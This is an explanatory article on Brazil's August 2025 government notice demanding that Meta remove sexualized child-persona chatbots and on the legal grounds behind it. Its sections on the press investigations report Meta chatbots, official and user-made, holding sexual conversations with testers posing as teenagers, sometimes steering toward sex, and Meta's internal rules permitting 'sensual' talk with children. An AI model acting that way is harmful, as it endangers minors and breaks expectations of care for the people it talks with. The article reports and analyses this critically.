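# Brazil's 2025 demand that Meta remove sexualized child-persona chatbots

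## Meta's chatbots and the reports that preceded the notice

On 15 August 2025 the Advocacia-Geral da União (AGU), the legal office of Brazil's federal government, sent a formal notice to Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, demanding that it remove chatbots with childlike language and appearance that held sexual conversations. Users had built these chatbots with Meta AI Studio, the company's chatbot-making tool, according to Brasil de Fato's *Brazil demands Meta take down AI bots simulating sexual chats with minors* (2025).

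### The AGU and its notices

The AGU represents the federal government in and out of court and gives the executive legal advice. It does not bring criminal charges, which is the role of the Ministério Público, a public prosecution service independent of the government. The chatbot notice came from an AGU unit, the Procuradoria Nacional da União de Defesa da Democracia (PNDD), which is responsible for defending democracy. According to PPC Land, a marketing trade site that quotes the notice at length, the Presidency's communication secretariat, Secom, had asked the unit to look into the matter.

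An extrajudicial notice is a written demand that one party sends another without going through a court. Before the August notice about the chatbots, the PNDD had already sent Meta at least two that year, on other subjects. In January the AGU used notice no. 2 of 2025 to ask Meta to explain the end of its fact-checking programme and other changes. Brasil de Fato reported at the time that Jorge Messias, the head of the AGU, gave the company 72 hours to answer and raised the possibility of a lawsuit if it did not. The AGU's notice no. 33 of 2025, in which Secom was also involved, dealt with what the office called manifest disinformation.

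Such a notice carries no penalty, and an AFP report in NDTV says the request to Meta included no sanctions. Digital Policy Alert's *Brazil*, an entry in a database of digital regulation, classifies the notice as an "interim ruling", which overstates it, because the AGU is not a court and must ask a judge to compel a company. Its dealings with the chat platform Discord a year later suggest the usual steps. In August 2026 AGU lawyers met Discord's representatives over age checks and child protection. The office was considering a conduct agreement, in which a company binds itself to specified changes, and a lawsuit if Discord failed to comply, according to Agência Brasil's *AGU se reúne com Discord e cobra proteção de crianças na plataforma* (2026). By 21 September it had again asked the federal court in Brasília to oblige Discord to act, as Brasil de Fato's *AGU reitera ação para obrigar Discord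 a proteger usuários* (2026) reported.

The notice created a dated record that Meta had been told about the chatbots, which would make it hard for the company to claim ignorance later. Such a record has mattered more since June 2025, when Brazil's Supreme Court expanded the cases in which a platform can be held liable for users' content without a prior court order. Encarnação (2025), discussing the Meta notice in *A responsabilidade das plataformas digitais*, lists failure to act despite unmistakable knowledge of illegal material among the grounds for liability.

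### Making a chatbot in AI Studio

AI Studio users can create a chatbot without programming by choosing a name and a picture and writing instructions about who the character is and how it talks. Meta's language model then generates each reply from those instructions and the incoming message. A child-persona chatbot, meaning one whose name, image or way of speaking presents it as a child or adolescent, therefore combines a user's persona with text generated by Meta's model. Meta's rules do not allow an AI character to present as under 18, according to the company statement in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta's response on Brazil's demand to remove AI chatbots*.

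Other people can then talk to the character through Meta's apps. In April 2025 the Argentine newspaper La Voz described the company's chatbots as available to any Meta user, including minors. The minimum age on the platforms is 13. At the end of that month the technology news site 404 Media reported that minors got an error message when they opened AI Studio, the page where users create and discover chatbots, but that the page still worked for adults.

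That block evidently left teenagers other ways to reach the chatbots. According to PPC Land's account of the notice, the AGU was still complaining in August that no filter kept users between 13 and 18 away from them. The Decoder's *Meta updates its chatbots to block sensitive and romantic conversations with teens* (2025) did not report further restrictions on minors' access to problematic personas until 30 August. One plausible reading is that Meta had closed the catalogue to teenagers but left many of the characters open to anyone who reached them another way. The chatbots were in circulation in Brazil by July 2025, when the news outlet Núcleo reported on them.

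### Two harms

Much of the coverage mixes two problems that are worth separating. The first is a chatbot, whatever its persona, having a sexual conversation with a minor. The child using the chatbot is at risk, and the obvious remedies are age checks and a model that behaves differently with young users.

The other harm is a chatbot posing as a minor for a user of any age, so the only human in the conversation may be an adult. SaferNet Brasil runs a hotline for reports of online crime. Its *Nota Técnica 02/2025* (2025) counts erotic text about child characters as abuse material even when it depicts no real child, and calls it a serious error to treat AI-generated material as a lesser form of violence. Even perfect age verification would not prevent this harm. Preventing it requires control over which characters people may create and what the model will write in character.

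When a fourteen-year-old opens a sexualized child-persona chatbot, the chatbot is both imitating a child and interacting with one. But the two are often confused. PPC Land's headline about the Brazilian notice, for example, referred to "AI chatbots targeting children", although the chatbots at issue were imitating children.

### Abuse images on Instagram, April 2025

Núcleo began its first investigation in January 2025, when Meta announced that it would relax some of its moderation policies in the United States. The Pulitzer Center, an American non-profit that funds journalism, supported the work, and its *How AI-Generated Child Abuse Material Bypassed Meta's Safety Systems* (2025) names Sofia Schurig as the investigation's lead reporter. The team started from a website that hosted AI-generated abuse images and traced it to an Instagram profile. They then mapped further profiles and their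 links to subscription sites and to WhatsApp and Telegram groups, and downloaded and read the groups' chat histories.

The English version of the report, the Pulitzer Center's *Instagram Is Full of Openly Available AI-Generated Child Abuse Content* (2 April 2025), counts 14 profiles with hundreds of thousands of followers in total. All posted AI-generated images of sexualized figures with childlike faces. Two led followers to groups where members also shared links to abuse material showing real children.

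After Núcleo contacted Meta in mid-March, 12 of the 14 profiles were removed. All 14 were gone by 15 April, and Meta's press office in Brazil confirmed that the report was the reason, according to the Pulitzer Center (2025). In a written reply, Meta cited its strict rules against sexualizing children, "both real and AI-generated", but did not answer a question about whether its automated detection could recognise AI-generated images. The standard method compares a file with digital fingerprints of known abuse images, and a newly generated image has no fingerprint on record to match.

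The investigation is evidence about Meta's moderation. Meta had a rule that plainly covered the material, but the accounts stayed up until journalists gave it the list. None of these findings involve chatbots, so strictly speaking the investigation documents neither of the two harms.

The report also led Senacon, the National Consumer Secretariat in Brazil's Ministry of Justice, to open a monitoring procedure against Meta months before the AGU acted. Senacon uses such procedures to oversee and assess how companies treat consumers. Its head, Wadih Damous, forwarded the complaint to the Federal Police and the Digital Law Secretariat, the Pulitzer Center (2025) reported on 29 April.

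### The Wall Street Journal's tests, April 2025

In *Meta's Digital Companions Will Talk Sex With Users*, published in The Wall Street Journal on 26 April, Jeff Horwitz (2025) reported that staff in several departments had warned Meta about giving its AI personas a capacity for sexual role-play and about failing to shield underage users from it. Horwitz wrote that Meta, unlike its large competitors, allowed "romantic role-play" as part of a full range of social interaction.

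The newspaper had begun testing in January, according to the AI Incident Database, a public register of harms involving AI. EMARKETER's *Meta's AI companions will cross the line with teens, researchers find* reports that its testers posed as 13- to 17-year-olds and held hundreds of conversations. They tried Meta's official assistant and chatbots that users had made. Engadget's *Meta's AI chatbots were reportedly able to engage in sexual conversations* reports that both kinds would take part in sexually explicit conversations and sometimes steered towards them. The chatbots carried on when the tester claimed to be underage or when the chatbot's own persona was a minor. Some of the conversations used celebrities' voices, although Meta had assured those celebrities that it would prevent such use.

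Of the reports that preceded the notice, this one has the clearest direct evidence of both harms. Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, also lists both findings: sexual conversations with accounts set up for minors, and sexual conversations from user-made chatbots that simulated minors. The testers were adults deliberately testing the system, so the results show what it would do when someone tried, but not how many real teenagers had such conversations.

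Meta responded by announcing "additional measures" to stop users from manipulating the chatbots into extreme behaviour, La Voz reported, which puts the fault with the user. The finding that some chatbots steered the conversations themselves counts against that defence. Fortune (2025) confirmed on 28 April that Meta had changed the chatbots' behaviour after the article. The change seems to have been partial, since the AI Incident Database records that Meta adjusted some safeguards but reportedly still allowed certain role-play with underage personas. If so, this was the gap the AGU complained about in August.

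### Child-persona chatbots on Instagram, July 2025

Núcleo's second report, which PPC Land dates to 23 July, was the closest in substance to the notice, as it covered Meta AI chatbots that simulated sexualized children. *Chatbots, Digital Violence, and AI* (2025), by IRIS, a Brazilian research institute on internet and society, gives a fuller secondhand account. It reports that Núcleo found sexualized chatbots accessible and widely popular on Instagram despite Meta's policies, including profiles that simulated children or teenagers in sexual interactions.

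Neither account gives the number of chatbots Núcleo examined or the number of conversations those chatbots had held. IRIS describes circulation among "millions of Brazilian users", which indicates the size of the possible audience but little about actual use. On this evidence, Núcleo documented the child-persona harm. IRIS treats contact between minors and these chatbots as a serious risk, but it reports only that minors could reach them and gives no figures for how many did.

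IRIS also describes many of the characters as infantilized women. Such characters complicate any rule based on a persona's age. If moderators apply a ban on characters under 18 literally, a creator can avoid it by giving a character a diminutive name and childish speech but leaving its age unstated.

### Meta's internal rules, August 2025

The last of the four investigations appeared the day before the notice. Reuters' *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids* (2025), published on 14 August and again written by Horwitz, was based on an internal Meta document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". The document, which Meta confirmed was authentic, ran to more than 200 pages and defined which chatbot behaviour staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's AI products. Horwitz reported that Meta's legal, public policy and engineering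 staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved it. The standards described what the company would tolerate, which the document said was not necessarily "ideal or even preferable".

It allowed "romantic or sensual" conversation with a child and descriptions of a child's attractiveness. One example it listed as acceptable was a remark to an eight-year-old. It forbade describing sexual actions to a child in role-play, a limit that the article *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails* quotes, and describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. The age in the last rule is odd because users of Meta's platforms must be at least 13, so the rule as Reuters quoted it protected only children too young to have accounts and did not mention teenagers.

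After Reuters sent questions in early August, Meta deleted the passages that allowed chatbots to flirt and engage in romantic role-play with children. Three groups of staff had approved the text, but Meta spokesman Andy Stone called the passages "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and said such conversations should never have been allowed. He said Meta's policies prohibit content that sexualizes children and sexualized role-play between adults and minors, but acknowledged that enforcement had been inconsistent. Meta declined to provide the revised document, so outsiders could not check what had replaced the deleted passages.

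The Reuters findings concern chatbots talking with minors. Horwitz mentions child-persona chatbots only in passing, citing an earlier Fast Company report that some of Meta's sexually suggestive chatbots resembled children. The AGU drew on both Reuters and Núcleo, according to PPC Land. This may explain why its notice demanded that Meta remove child-persona chatbots and also asked how the company kept minors away from sexual content.

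Reuters also cited Evelyn Douek, who studies the regulation of online speech at Stanford Law School. She distinguished between a platform that lets a user post troubling content and one that produces such content itself, and said the law was unsettled on the second case. Meta does some of both with user-made chatbots in AI Studio, because it hosts the user's persona and generates the persona's words.

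### Brazil in August 2025

The public was already angry about the sexualization of children online when the notice was issued. On 6 August, the influencer and comedian Felipe Bressanim, known as Felca, published a video accusing content creators of profiting from sexualized videos of children and adolescents. He called it "Adultização", a word for pushing children into adult looks and behaviour. By 19 August, the video had 46 million views and more than 270,000 comments, according to SaferNet Brasil.

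SaferNet credits the video with a surge in reports to its hotline, but its own totals don't fit that account well. The hotline received 6,278 reports of suspected child sexual abuse or exploitation between 1 and 18 August, and 3,246 of them came after the video. The other 3,000 or so came in the first few days of the month, at a higher daily rate than in the two weeks that followed. The video had a clearer effect in Congress, where members introduced dozens of bills within days and attention turned to an existing bill, pending since 2022, on the duties of digital services towards children.

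A criminal case against Hytalo Santos, a well-known influencer accused of sexually exploiting minors, added to the outrage. PPC Land reported that Santos had posted content on Instagram in which partly undressed minors performed suggestive dances. The case involved real children and no AI, but Núcleo had found the chatbots on the same platform.

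## What the notice of 15 August 2025 said and demanded

Most of what is publicly known about the notice comes from secondary sources. PPC Land quotes the document at length, Digital Policy Alert summarises its demands and legal basis, and the news agency AFP quotes the AGU's statement announcing it. The AGU filed the matter under federal protocol number (NUP) 00170.003528/2025-45.

### From Secom's referral to the announcement

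The date Secom referred the chatbots to the PNDD is not public. The protocol number is consistent with a referral from Secom, because its opening digits also appear on notice no. 33, where the AGU listed Secom as the interested party.

The PNDD was a slightly odd place to send a child-protection complaint. When the AGU set out the unit's powers in its January notice to Meta, it cited the task of representing the federal government against disinformation about public policies. A chatbot posing as a child is not disinformation in the ordinary sense. But notice no. 33 had come about in the same way, and habit may explain the choice better than the unit's formal powers do.

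Two AGU lawyers, Maria Beatriz de Menezes Costa Oliveira and Raphael Ramos Monteiro de Souza, signed the notice on Friday 15 August. Reuters had published its report on Meta's internal rules the day before, so the AGU must have finished the notice quickly, although Núcleo's report on the chatbots had been out for three weeks.

The AGU announced the notice on Monday 18 August. Brasil de Fato reports that the AGU also sent it that day, but the AFP story published by NDTV, *Brazil Asks Meta To Remove Chatbots That 'Eroticise' Children*, says the AGU had sent it "last week". AFP's version is more likely because it matches the date of signature, and Digital Policy Alert also reports that the AGU issued the notice on the 15th. Brasil de Fato probably confused the day of the announcement with the day the notice was sent.

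### The three chatbots

The AGU cited the press reports and also offered its own evidence. According to PPC Land, Brazilian authorities tested three chatbots, "Bebezinha", "Minha Novinha" and "Safadinha", each made by a different account, and put screenshots of the conversations in the notice. The screenshots show the chatbots holding explicit sexual conversations, describing bodies and taking part in role-play.

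In *Meta's AI Is a 'Concrete Risk' to Kids, Says Brazil*, Khanna translates the names as "little baby", "my young girl" and "naughty girl". All three use the Portuguese feminine diminutive, which marks something as small or endearing. "Bebezinha" comes from the word for baby and refers most directly to childhood. "Novinha" comes from the word for young or new and is Brazilian slang for a teenage girl or young woman, often with a sexual overtone. "Safadinha" comes from a word for naughty or shameless that doesn't indicate age, so only the diminutive suggests youth.

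Names like these suggest a child but don't prove it, because Brazilians often use diminutives for adults, and couples call each other baby in Portuguese as they do in English. The AGU's case that these were child personas therefore also depends on how the chatbots talked, and for "Safadinha" it depends almost entirely on that. PPC Land says the conversation patterns were childlike too.

Three examples are enough to show that Meta's safeguards had failed. Each chatbot passed whatever checks Meta applied when a user created it, stayed available long enough for officials to find it, and ran on a Meta model that kept writing sexual dialogue in character. Three separate accounts were involved, so one persistent user can't explain the failure. It is unclear from the published reports how hard the testers had to push. A chatbot that turns a greeting into a sexual conversation is stronger evidence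 against Meta than one that does so only after long coaxing.

The three examples cannot show how common such chatbots were. Officials picked them because they were bad, and nobody has published how many chatbots they looked at, how many of those refused, or how many people had used these three. The AGU nevertheless wrote of a "proliferation" of such chatbots, which three screenshotted examples don't establish. It also called the problem "not mere misuse of technology, but a concrete and systemic threat". The word "systemic" has better support from Reuters, which had shown that Meta's written standards tolerated romantic conversation with children. Such a rule affects every chatbot built on the company's models.

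### Users between 13 and 18

The AGU's complaint that there was no filter for users between 13 and 18 covers teenagers who give their real age as well as those who lie about it. A fourteen-year-old who gives a true birth date is allowed an Instagram account, so a stricter check at sign-up would not keep that user away from the chatbots. Meta would have to use the age it has on record to decide which chatbots each account can open, and deal separately with children who had registered as adults.

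According to PPC Land, the complaint was that there was no filter for this age group, while Brasil de Fato reports that it was about a lack of effective filters. The milder wording is easier to defend because Meta had been showing minors an error message on the AI Studio page since April.

It is also unclear whether the AGU tested the chatbots from a teenager's account. PPC Land links their availability to Meta's minimum age and mentions no such test. If the officials used only adult accounts, their screenshots support the complaint about child personas but can't show whether Meta lets minors in, so the complaint about access rests on the press reports and Meta's published age limit. The AGU also cited no usage figures when it warned that such chatbots could reach an ever larger audience, "exponentially" raising the risk to minors.

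The age argument also could not justify removing the chatbots altogether, because an effective age filter would have resolved the problem while leaving "Bebezinha" online for adults. To ask for removal, the AGU had to claim further, as it did in its public statement, that these chatbots "promote the eroticization of children", whoever is using them.

### The two demands

The AGU demanded that Meta immediately remove chatbots that use childlike language to promote sexual content, including the three it named. It also demanded that Meta explain what it was doing to keep children and adolescents away from sexual or erotic content in Meta AI, including when built into Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. It based both demands on Brazil's constitution, its child-protection and criminal law, and Meta's Community Standards.

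The removal demand covered a category of chatbots, so Meta could not satisfy it by deleting only three. The company would have to find the rest itself and decide which ones counted as childlike, a term that accounts of the notice don't define. This made compliance hard to verify, because outsiders could check whether those three were gone but not whether Meta had found the others.

In another notice to Meta that year, no. 4, the AGU (2025) had asked the company to immediately remove posts that the Ministry of Education had complained about or, failing that, to label them as disinformation. No such alternative appears in the accounts of the chatbot notice, and a label, though it may correct a false claim, would do nothing about a sexualized child character.

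The demand for an explanation was broader than the demand for removal but required less of Meta. It covered any sexual content that minors might reach through Meta AI, whether or not a chatbot was imitating a child. But Meta only had to provide information, and could have complied fully by describing its existing measures, however poor they were. None of the accounts mention the AGU asking how many chatbots were imitating children or how many minors had talked to them, which its three examples could not show. Nor do they mention a demand that Meta stop users from creating replacements for the chatbots it removed.

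### The 72 hours

Accounts of the deadline differ. Digital Policy Alert reports that Meta had to remove the chatbots immediately and had 72 hours to present its protective measures. PPC Land and Khanna's newsletter report that it had 72 hours to do both.

Digital Policy Alert's reading is more convincing, though only the wording of the notice could settle this. AFP quotes the AGU as saying that Meta must act "immediately" on the chatbots, and PPC Land's own list of the demands begins with "immediate removal". A three-day deadline fits a request for information better than a demand for immediate action, and in January the AGU had given Meta 72 hours to answer questions.

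The AGU counted the weekend toward its January deadline. An AGU lawyer signed the January notice electronically at 14:05 on a Friday, AGU head Jorge Messias announced the time limit a few minutes later, and the term ended on the Monday afternoon, Brasil de Fato reported. On the same basis, 72 hours from Friday 15 August ended on Monday 18 August, the day the AGU told the public about the notice. The deadline had passed on either reading by the time The Jakarta Post ran AFP's story, *Brazil asks Meta to remove chatbots that 'eroticize' children* (2025), on 19 August. If Brasil de Fato were right that the AGU sent the notice on 18 August, Meta would have had until Thursday 21 August.

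The AGU set no penalty for missing the deadline, but it reminded Meta that platforms in Brazil must take down users' illicit content even without a court order. Khanna writes that the government signalled further legal steps if Meta did not comply, but AFP's report of the announcement contains no such threat.

### The January notice and the April lawsuit

Two earlier disputes between the AGU and Meta in 2025 give some idea of what could follow. The notice of 10 January on fact-checking, sent seven months before the chatbot notice, consisted mostly of questions. The AGU asked about the design of Meta's algorithms and any new channel for complaints, and whether Meta would publish data on Community Notes, the system in which users add context to one another's posts in place of professional fact-checkers. It also asked how Meta would meet its duty of care on several subjects, including the protection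 of children and adolescents, which Messias put first when he described the notice to the press.

Reuters' *Brazil gives Meta 72 hours to explain changes to fact-checking program* (2025) reported that it was unclear what would happen once the deadline expired. Meta replied that it was ending fact-checking only in the United States "at this time" and would refine Community Notes there before introducing them abroad, according to Fortune (2025). Meta said the changes to its content rules were "limited" to its hate speech policy, as *Brazil says Meta hate speech policy changes do not fit with local law* reported, but those changes did apply in Brazil. Among other things, they let users link sexual identity with mental disorder.

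The AGU considered the reply inadequate. It declared the new hate-speech terms incompatible with Brazilian law and, with other ministries, called a public hearing for 16 January, Congresso em Foco reported. According to the AGU's year-end review (2025), 34 specialists and civil-society representatives took part in the hearing that month, and the AGU sent 78 contributions from it to the Supreme Court as material for cases on platform liability, including the one the court decided in June. The AGU cited that June ruling in its August chatbot notice to Meta. It is impossible to tell how much the contributions influenced the judges, but the January dispute helped the AGU put its case on platforms before the court.

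In the April case, the AGU went directly to court. On 28 April it sued Meta's Brazilian subsidiary over fraudulent advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, using a public civil action, a suit that protects collective interests. In its petition, *Ação Civil Pública*, the AGU asked for urgent relief, an order issued before the final judgment. Its evidence was a study by NetLab, a research laboratory at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro. NetLab had identified 1,770 fraudulent advertisements between 10 and 21 January, according to Congresso em Foco's *AGU move ação contra Meta para impedir golpes com símbolos do governo* (2025). The advertisements carried the marks of federal programmes and agencies, and some used AI to manipulate politicians' faces. They promised people money, often in return for a bogus fee.

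Rede Onda Digital reported that the AGU accused Meta of illicit enrichment and of causing collective moral damages, and that the company declined to comment. The AGU wanted the court to impose preventive measures. It also wanted Meta to calculate its earnings from the 1,770 advertisements and pay that sum into a public fund for collective rights (Campos da Silva, 2025).

The suit shows that the AGU was willing to take Meta to court, but it was about a different subject from the January notice, so it doesn't show the AGU suing over an unsatisfactory reply. The AGU also had a stronger basis for this suit than it would have had for one over the chatbots in August. It had a count from an outside laboratory rather than three examples, and advertisers had paid Meta to run the material, which gave the AGU a sum to claim.

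Most of the unit's notices do not lead to a lawsuit. According to the AGU's review, the PNDD sent 141 extrajudicial notices in 2025, and recipients complied with 88% of them in part or in full. That leaves about 17 that they did not comply with at all. The review describes the notices as a tool against disinformation. The PNDD filed seven lawsuits during the year, in what the review calls more complex cases. Even if all seven followed unmet notices, about ten other unmet notices would have led to no lawsuit. The 88% is the AGU's own figure, and because it includes partial compliance, it would probably cover a company that deleted three named chatbots but left the rest of the category online.

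## The legal grounds and how far they reach

If the AGU had sued Meta over the chatbots, it would have had to show which law the chatbots broke. Digital Policy Alert's *Attorney General of the Union and Office of the Solicitor General* lists the legal bases of the notice. Two of them, Article 131 of the Constitution and Complementary Law 73 of 1993, only establish that the AGU may act for the federal government. The substantive grounds are Article 227 of the Constitution, the 1990 statute on children and adolescents (Estatuto da Criança e do Adolescente, ECA), Article 217-A of the Penal Code, Meta's Community Standards and a June 2025 ruling by the Supreme Court (Supremo Tribunal Federal, STF).

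### The Constitution and the children's statute

Article 227 obliges the family, society and the state to give absolute priority to protecting children and adolescents, including from negligence, exploitation and violence. The AGU argued that the chatbots violated this principle of full protection. The article doesn't mention companies, but Encarnação argues that it binds private parties too, and that a child's dignity must prevail when it conflicts with freedom of enterprise.

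Article 227 states a principle and contains no test for when a character is childlike or a conversation sexual. It is more useful for interpreting other rules than for deciding whether Meta must delete a particular chatbot. It also protects real people, including a fourteen-year-old who opens a sexualized chatbot, but not the imaginary child in an adult's conversation. To bring the adult's conversation under Article 227, the AGU would have to show that it endangers actual children. IRIS argues along these lines, saying that such chatbots normalize early sexualization and may encourage abusive behaviour in other users. This is plausible, but IRIS offers no measurements to support it.

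The AGU relied on an equally broad part of the ECA. According to PPC Land, the notice cited Article 3, which guarantees children and adolescents all fundamental rights and the conditions for their physical, mental, moral, spiritual and social development.

The ECA also contains specific sexual offences, which neither account of the notice mentions. Article 241-C punishes anyone who simulates a minor's participation in a sexually explicit scene by altering or assembling a photograph, video or other visual representation. A written conversation is not visual, and a chatbot's profile picture would count only if it showed such a scene. SaferNet's position that erotic text about child characters is abuse material therefore goes further than this article.

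Article 241-A, on distribution, is a little more promising because it covers photographs, videos and "other records" of explicit scenes involving a minor, and the ECA's definition of such scenes includes simulated activity. A prosecutor could call a chat log a record, but would still have to persuade a court that the article covers fictional minors. (Encarnação cites Article 241-B for distribution, but that article covers acquiring and possessing the material.) Article 241-D, on grooming, applies to any means of communication, so it would cover text. But it protects only children, whom the ECA defines as people under 12, and nobody that young is old enough for an account on Meta's platforms. The offender must also intend a sexual act with the child.

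### Article 217-A and the "libidinous act"

Article 217-A makes it a crime to have sexual intercourse or perform another "libidinous act" with a person under 14. At the time of the notice, the penalty was 8 to 15 years in prison, according to the text reproduced in an STF opinion. The AGU argued that a libidinous act is any sexual conduct aimed at satisfying someone's desire, "regardless of direct physical contact", PPC Land reports.

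Brazilian courts have moved partly in this direction. In 2016 the Superior Tribunal de Justiça (STJ), the highest court for most criminal law, let a prosecution under Article 217-A proceed against a man accused of paying to look at a naked girl without touching her. Polícia Civil de Santa Catarina's *Atualização da jurisprudência dos Tribunais Superiores* (2026), a police digest of case law, includes an STJ decision that the act need not last long. It also includes a rape case from 12 August 2025, three days before the AGU signed its notice, in which the STJ held unanimously that the offender need not be seeking sexual satisfaction, as long as he intends to force a libidinous act on the victim. The AGU's definition required more than the STJ did on that point.

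The offence requires a person to commit the act with another person who is under 14. That requirement, rather than physical contact, was always the main difficulty.

If a 13-year-old has a sexual conversation with one of the chatbots, the victim is young enough and, on the AGU's reading, the conversation could be a libidinous act, but there is no obvious offender. Software can't commit a crime, and in practice Brazil holds companies criminally liable only for environmental offences, so a prosecutor would need an individual who acted with intent. The chatbot's creator wrote the persona but probably doesn't know this 13-year-old exists, and Meta's engineers know even less about the conversation.

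The age limit in Article 217-A also leaves out most of the teenagers in the AGU's complaint, which was about users between 13 and 18. Among users who gave Meta their true age, the article protects only the 13-year-olds. A 2026 Brazilian government filing, in a case about how judges apply the article, recounts the argument that the limit is objective and leaves no room for judgments about a victim's maturity.

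Article 217-A requires a victim under 14, and nobody under 14 takes part when an adult talks to "Bebezinha". Brazilian judges may not extend a criminal offence by analogy, so the article cannot apply, however widely a court reads "libidinous act". PPC Land reports that the authorities wanted the article to cover simulated interactions, but the AGU's point about contact does not remove the requirement for a child victim.

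The AGU used criminal law for a civil purpose, not to prosecute anyone. It argued that the chatbots were illegal and that Meta had to remove them without waiting for a judge's order. Whether that argument holds depends on the STF's ruling.

### The Supreme Court's ruling on Article 19

Article 19 of the Marco Civil da Internet, Brazil's 2014 internet law, made a platform liable for users' posts only if it disobeyed a court order to remove them. ARTIGO 19 (2025), a free-expression campaign group named after Article 19 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, points out that the provision's stated purpose was to secure free expression and prevent censorship. Article 21 of the Marco Civil made an exception for private sexual images published without consent, for which a notice from the victim was enough.

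The STF changed this in two cases that had nothing to do with AI. The court's summary, *Responsabilidade de plataformas digitais por conteúdo de terceiros*, describes both. In RE 1.037.396 (which PPC Land wrongly gives as 1037196), someone used a fake Facebook profile to insult people, and Facebook left it up after a complaint. In RE 1.057.258, the social network Orkut refused to delete a community that mocked a teacher. On 26 June 2025 the justices voted 8 to 3 that Article 19 was partly unconstitutional because it gave too little protection to fundamental rights and democracy. They left the statute's text unchanged but set out how courts must apply it until Congress passes a new law.

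The court extended the approach of Article 21 to most illegal content. A platform that receives an out-of-court notice about a crime or other unlawful act and leaves the content up can be liable for the damage. Liability for offences against honour, such as defamation, still requires a court order.

The court set a stricter duty for a closed list of grave crimes, including those in Article 217-A of the Penal Code and Articles 240, 241-A, 241-C and 241-D of the ECA. Platforms must remove such content immediately, without waiting for a notice, but they are liable only for "systemic failure", meaning that they did not take adequate measures to prevent or remove it. Measures are adequate if they provide the highest level of safety the state of the art allows. An isolated piece of illegal content does not prove systemic failure, and the notice rule applies to it instead.

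The AGU's description of the chatbots as a "systemic threat" seems aimed at this stricter duty, but it does not fit the duty well. Encarnação writes as if the court had put the eroticization of children on its list, whereas the court listed specific offences by article number. The AGU would have to show that the chatbots fall under one of those offences, which raises the difficulties described above. A judge might also treat three examples as isolated cases, and Meta's internal standards would help the AGU mainly on chatbots talking with minors.

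The notice rule is easier to apply here because it covers unlawful acts as well as crimes. Under it, the AGU could argue that the chatbots violated the ECA's general protections without having to identify an offender or a victim under 14. This was its strongest argument for holding Meta liable.

The STF's 2025 ruling presumes a platform liable, even without a notice, for illegal content that comes from an "artificial distribution network (chatbot or robots)". Despite the word "chatbot", this passage concerns automated accounts that spread content, whereas an AI Studio character mostly answers whoever opens a chat with it. The STF removed the word in June 2026. Rebello and colleagues (2026), lawyers at the Brazilian firm Trench Rossi Watanabe, explain in *Brazil: STF Clarifies Liability Framework for Application Providers* that the new wording avoids suggesting that automation is unlawful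 in itself.

### The legal effect of a notice without a penalty

Under the notice rule, the AGU didn't need to attach a penalty, because leaving the three named chatbots online after receiving the notice could make Meta liable for the damage they caused. The clarified ruling, set out in Toffoli's *Proposta consolidada Ministro Dias Toffoli*, applies from 5 August 2025, ten days before the date of the notice. It also applies to continuing acts that began earlier, which Rebello and colleagues take to include older content that stayed online.

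The effect is weaker for the other chatbots the AGU wanted removed. Under Article 21, a notice is void unless it specifically identifies the material. The AGU identified three chatbots by name and by the accounts that created them. Its demand to remove every chatbot that uses childlike language for sexual content does not specifically identify any others, so Meta could argue that it had received no valid notice about them.

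It is also unsettled who may send such a notice. Article 21 was designed for the person in the image, and the platform must be able to check that the sender is entitled to complain. With a fictional child, no such person exists. The AGU can argue that it represents a collective interest, and the STF's wording does not exclude government offices. But according to Rebello and colleagues, the justices discussed more detailed requirements for valid notices in June 2026 and adopted none.

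The same clarification gave platforms a new defence. A company escapes liability under the notice rule if it examined the content diligently and can show reasonable doubt that it was illegal. WILMAP's *Supreme Court themes 533 and 987*, an entry in Stanford's database of internet liability law, also treats this as an exception to notice and takedown. The defence would help Meta most with written conversations between adults and an imaginary child, where the AGU's legal case is weakest. But the clarification also made a platform that fails to remove illegal content jointly liable with its author, so an injured party could claim the whole sum from Meta without first pursuing an anonymous Instagram user.

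Meta might also argue that the old court-order rule still applies to chats on WhatsApp. The STF kept that rule for private messaging services, but only for "interpersonal communications", whose secrecy the Constitution protects. This argument looks weak because a conversation with an AI character involves only one person, and the persona is open to other users.

### Who writes a chatbot's words

These platform liability rules concern content that third parties generate. A child-persona chatbot only partly fits that description because, in Evelyn Douek's terms, Meta hosts the persona but produces the replies.

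Meta's best reply is that its model is a tool and the person who created the chatbot is the author of what it says. This is persuasive if the creator told the character to act as a child and talk about sex, but much less so if the instructions only hinted at a young girl and the model supplied the rest. The creator doesn't see the replies beforehand, while Meta decides through training and filters what its model will write in any character. Meta had made such decisions about romantic talk with children in its internal standards.

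If a judge treated the replies as Meta's own content, the Article 19 ruling would not apply, and Meta would be responsible for them under ordinary civil law even without prior notice. The AGU invoked the ruling and reminded Meta of its duty to remove users' illicit content. This approach assumes that the replies are users' content, which suits Meta better. The AGU probably chose it because the ruling, then seven weeks old, directly supported removal without a court order, whereas no settled Brazilian rule made a company the author of what its language model writes.

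Takedown also works better for personas than for replies. Meta can delete a persona when someone reports it, but the chatbot generates each new reply only after a user sends a message, so preventing sexualized replies means changing the model or its filters.

Brazilian commentary on the case has mostly passed over the question of who is responsible for the chatbots' replies. Encarnação blames Meta's design as well as malicious users, because the company offered automation tools without adequate filters, but still analyses Meta's liability under a ruling on third-party content. IRIS argues that "merely hosting content" no longer protects large platforms. That is right about the persona, but it doesn't settle responsibility for the replies.

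Official documents about Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, are no clearer. In a joint act of January 2026, the Brazilian government described Grok as native to the platform and as reacting to users' commands. Another government document summarises complaints that blame X for leaving abusive images in its training material and for failing to ban users who requested illegal deepfakes. A later government monitoring plan refers to intimate content "generated by third parties" with AI, which treats the user as the author. That view fits Grok better than AI Studio, because a person who asks Grok for an image usually knows what they want, while the person who wrote an AI Studio persona may never see the conversation.

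### Meta's Community Standards

The AGU also argued that the chatbots broke Meta's own rules. According to PPC Land, these rules ban "implicitly sexual conversations in private messages with children", content that facilitates inappropriate interactions with children, and content that sexualizes real or fictional children. Because they ban sexualizing fictional children, the rules are the only ground in the notice that plainly covers an adult talking to a child-persona chatbot. The ban on sexual messages to children applies less clearly to chatbots, since Meta presumably wrote it for human users.

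The AGU makes this argument routinely. Its May notice to Meta on disinformation cited the platform's terms of use alongside the Constitution and the Civil Code. The subject line of a later notice on vaccination (AGU, 2025) refers to violation of "the law and the terms of use".

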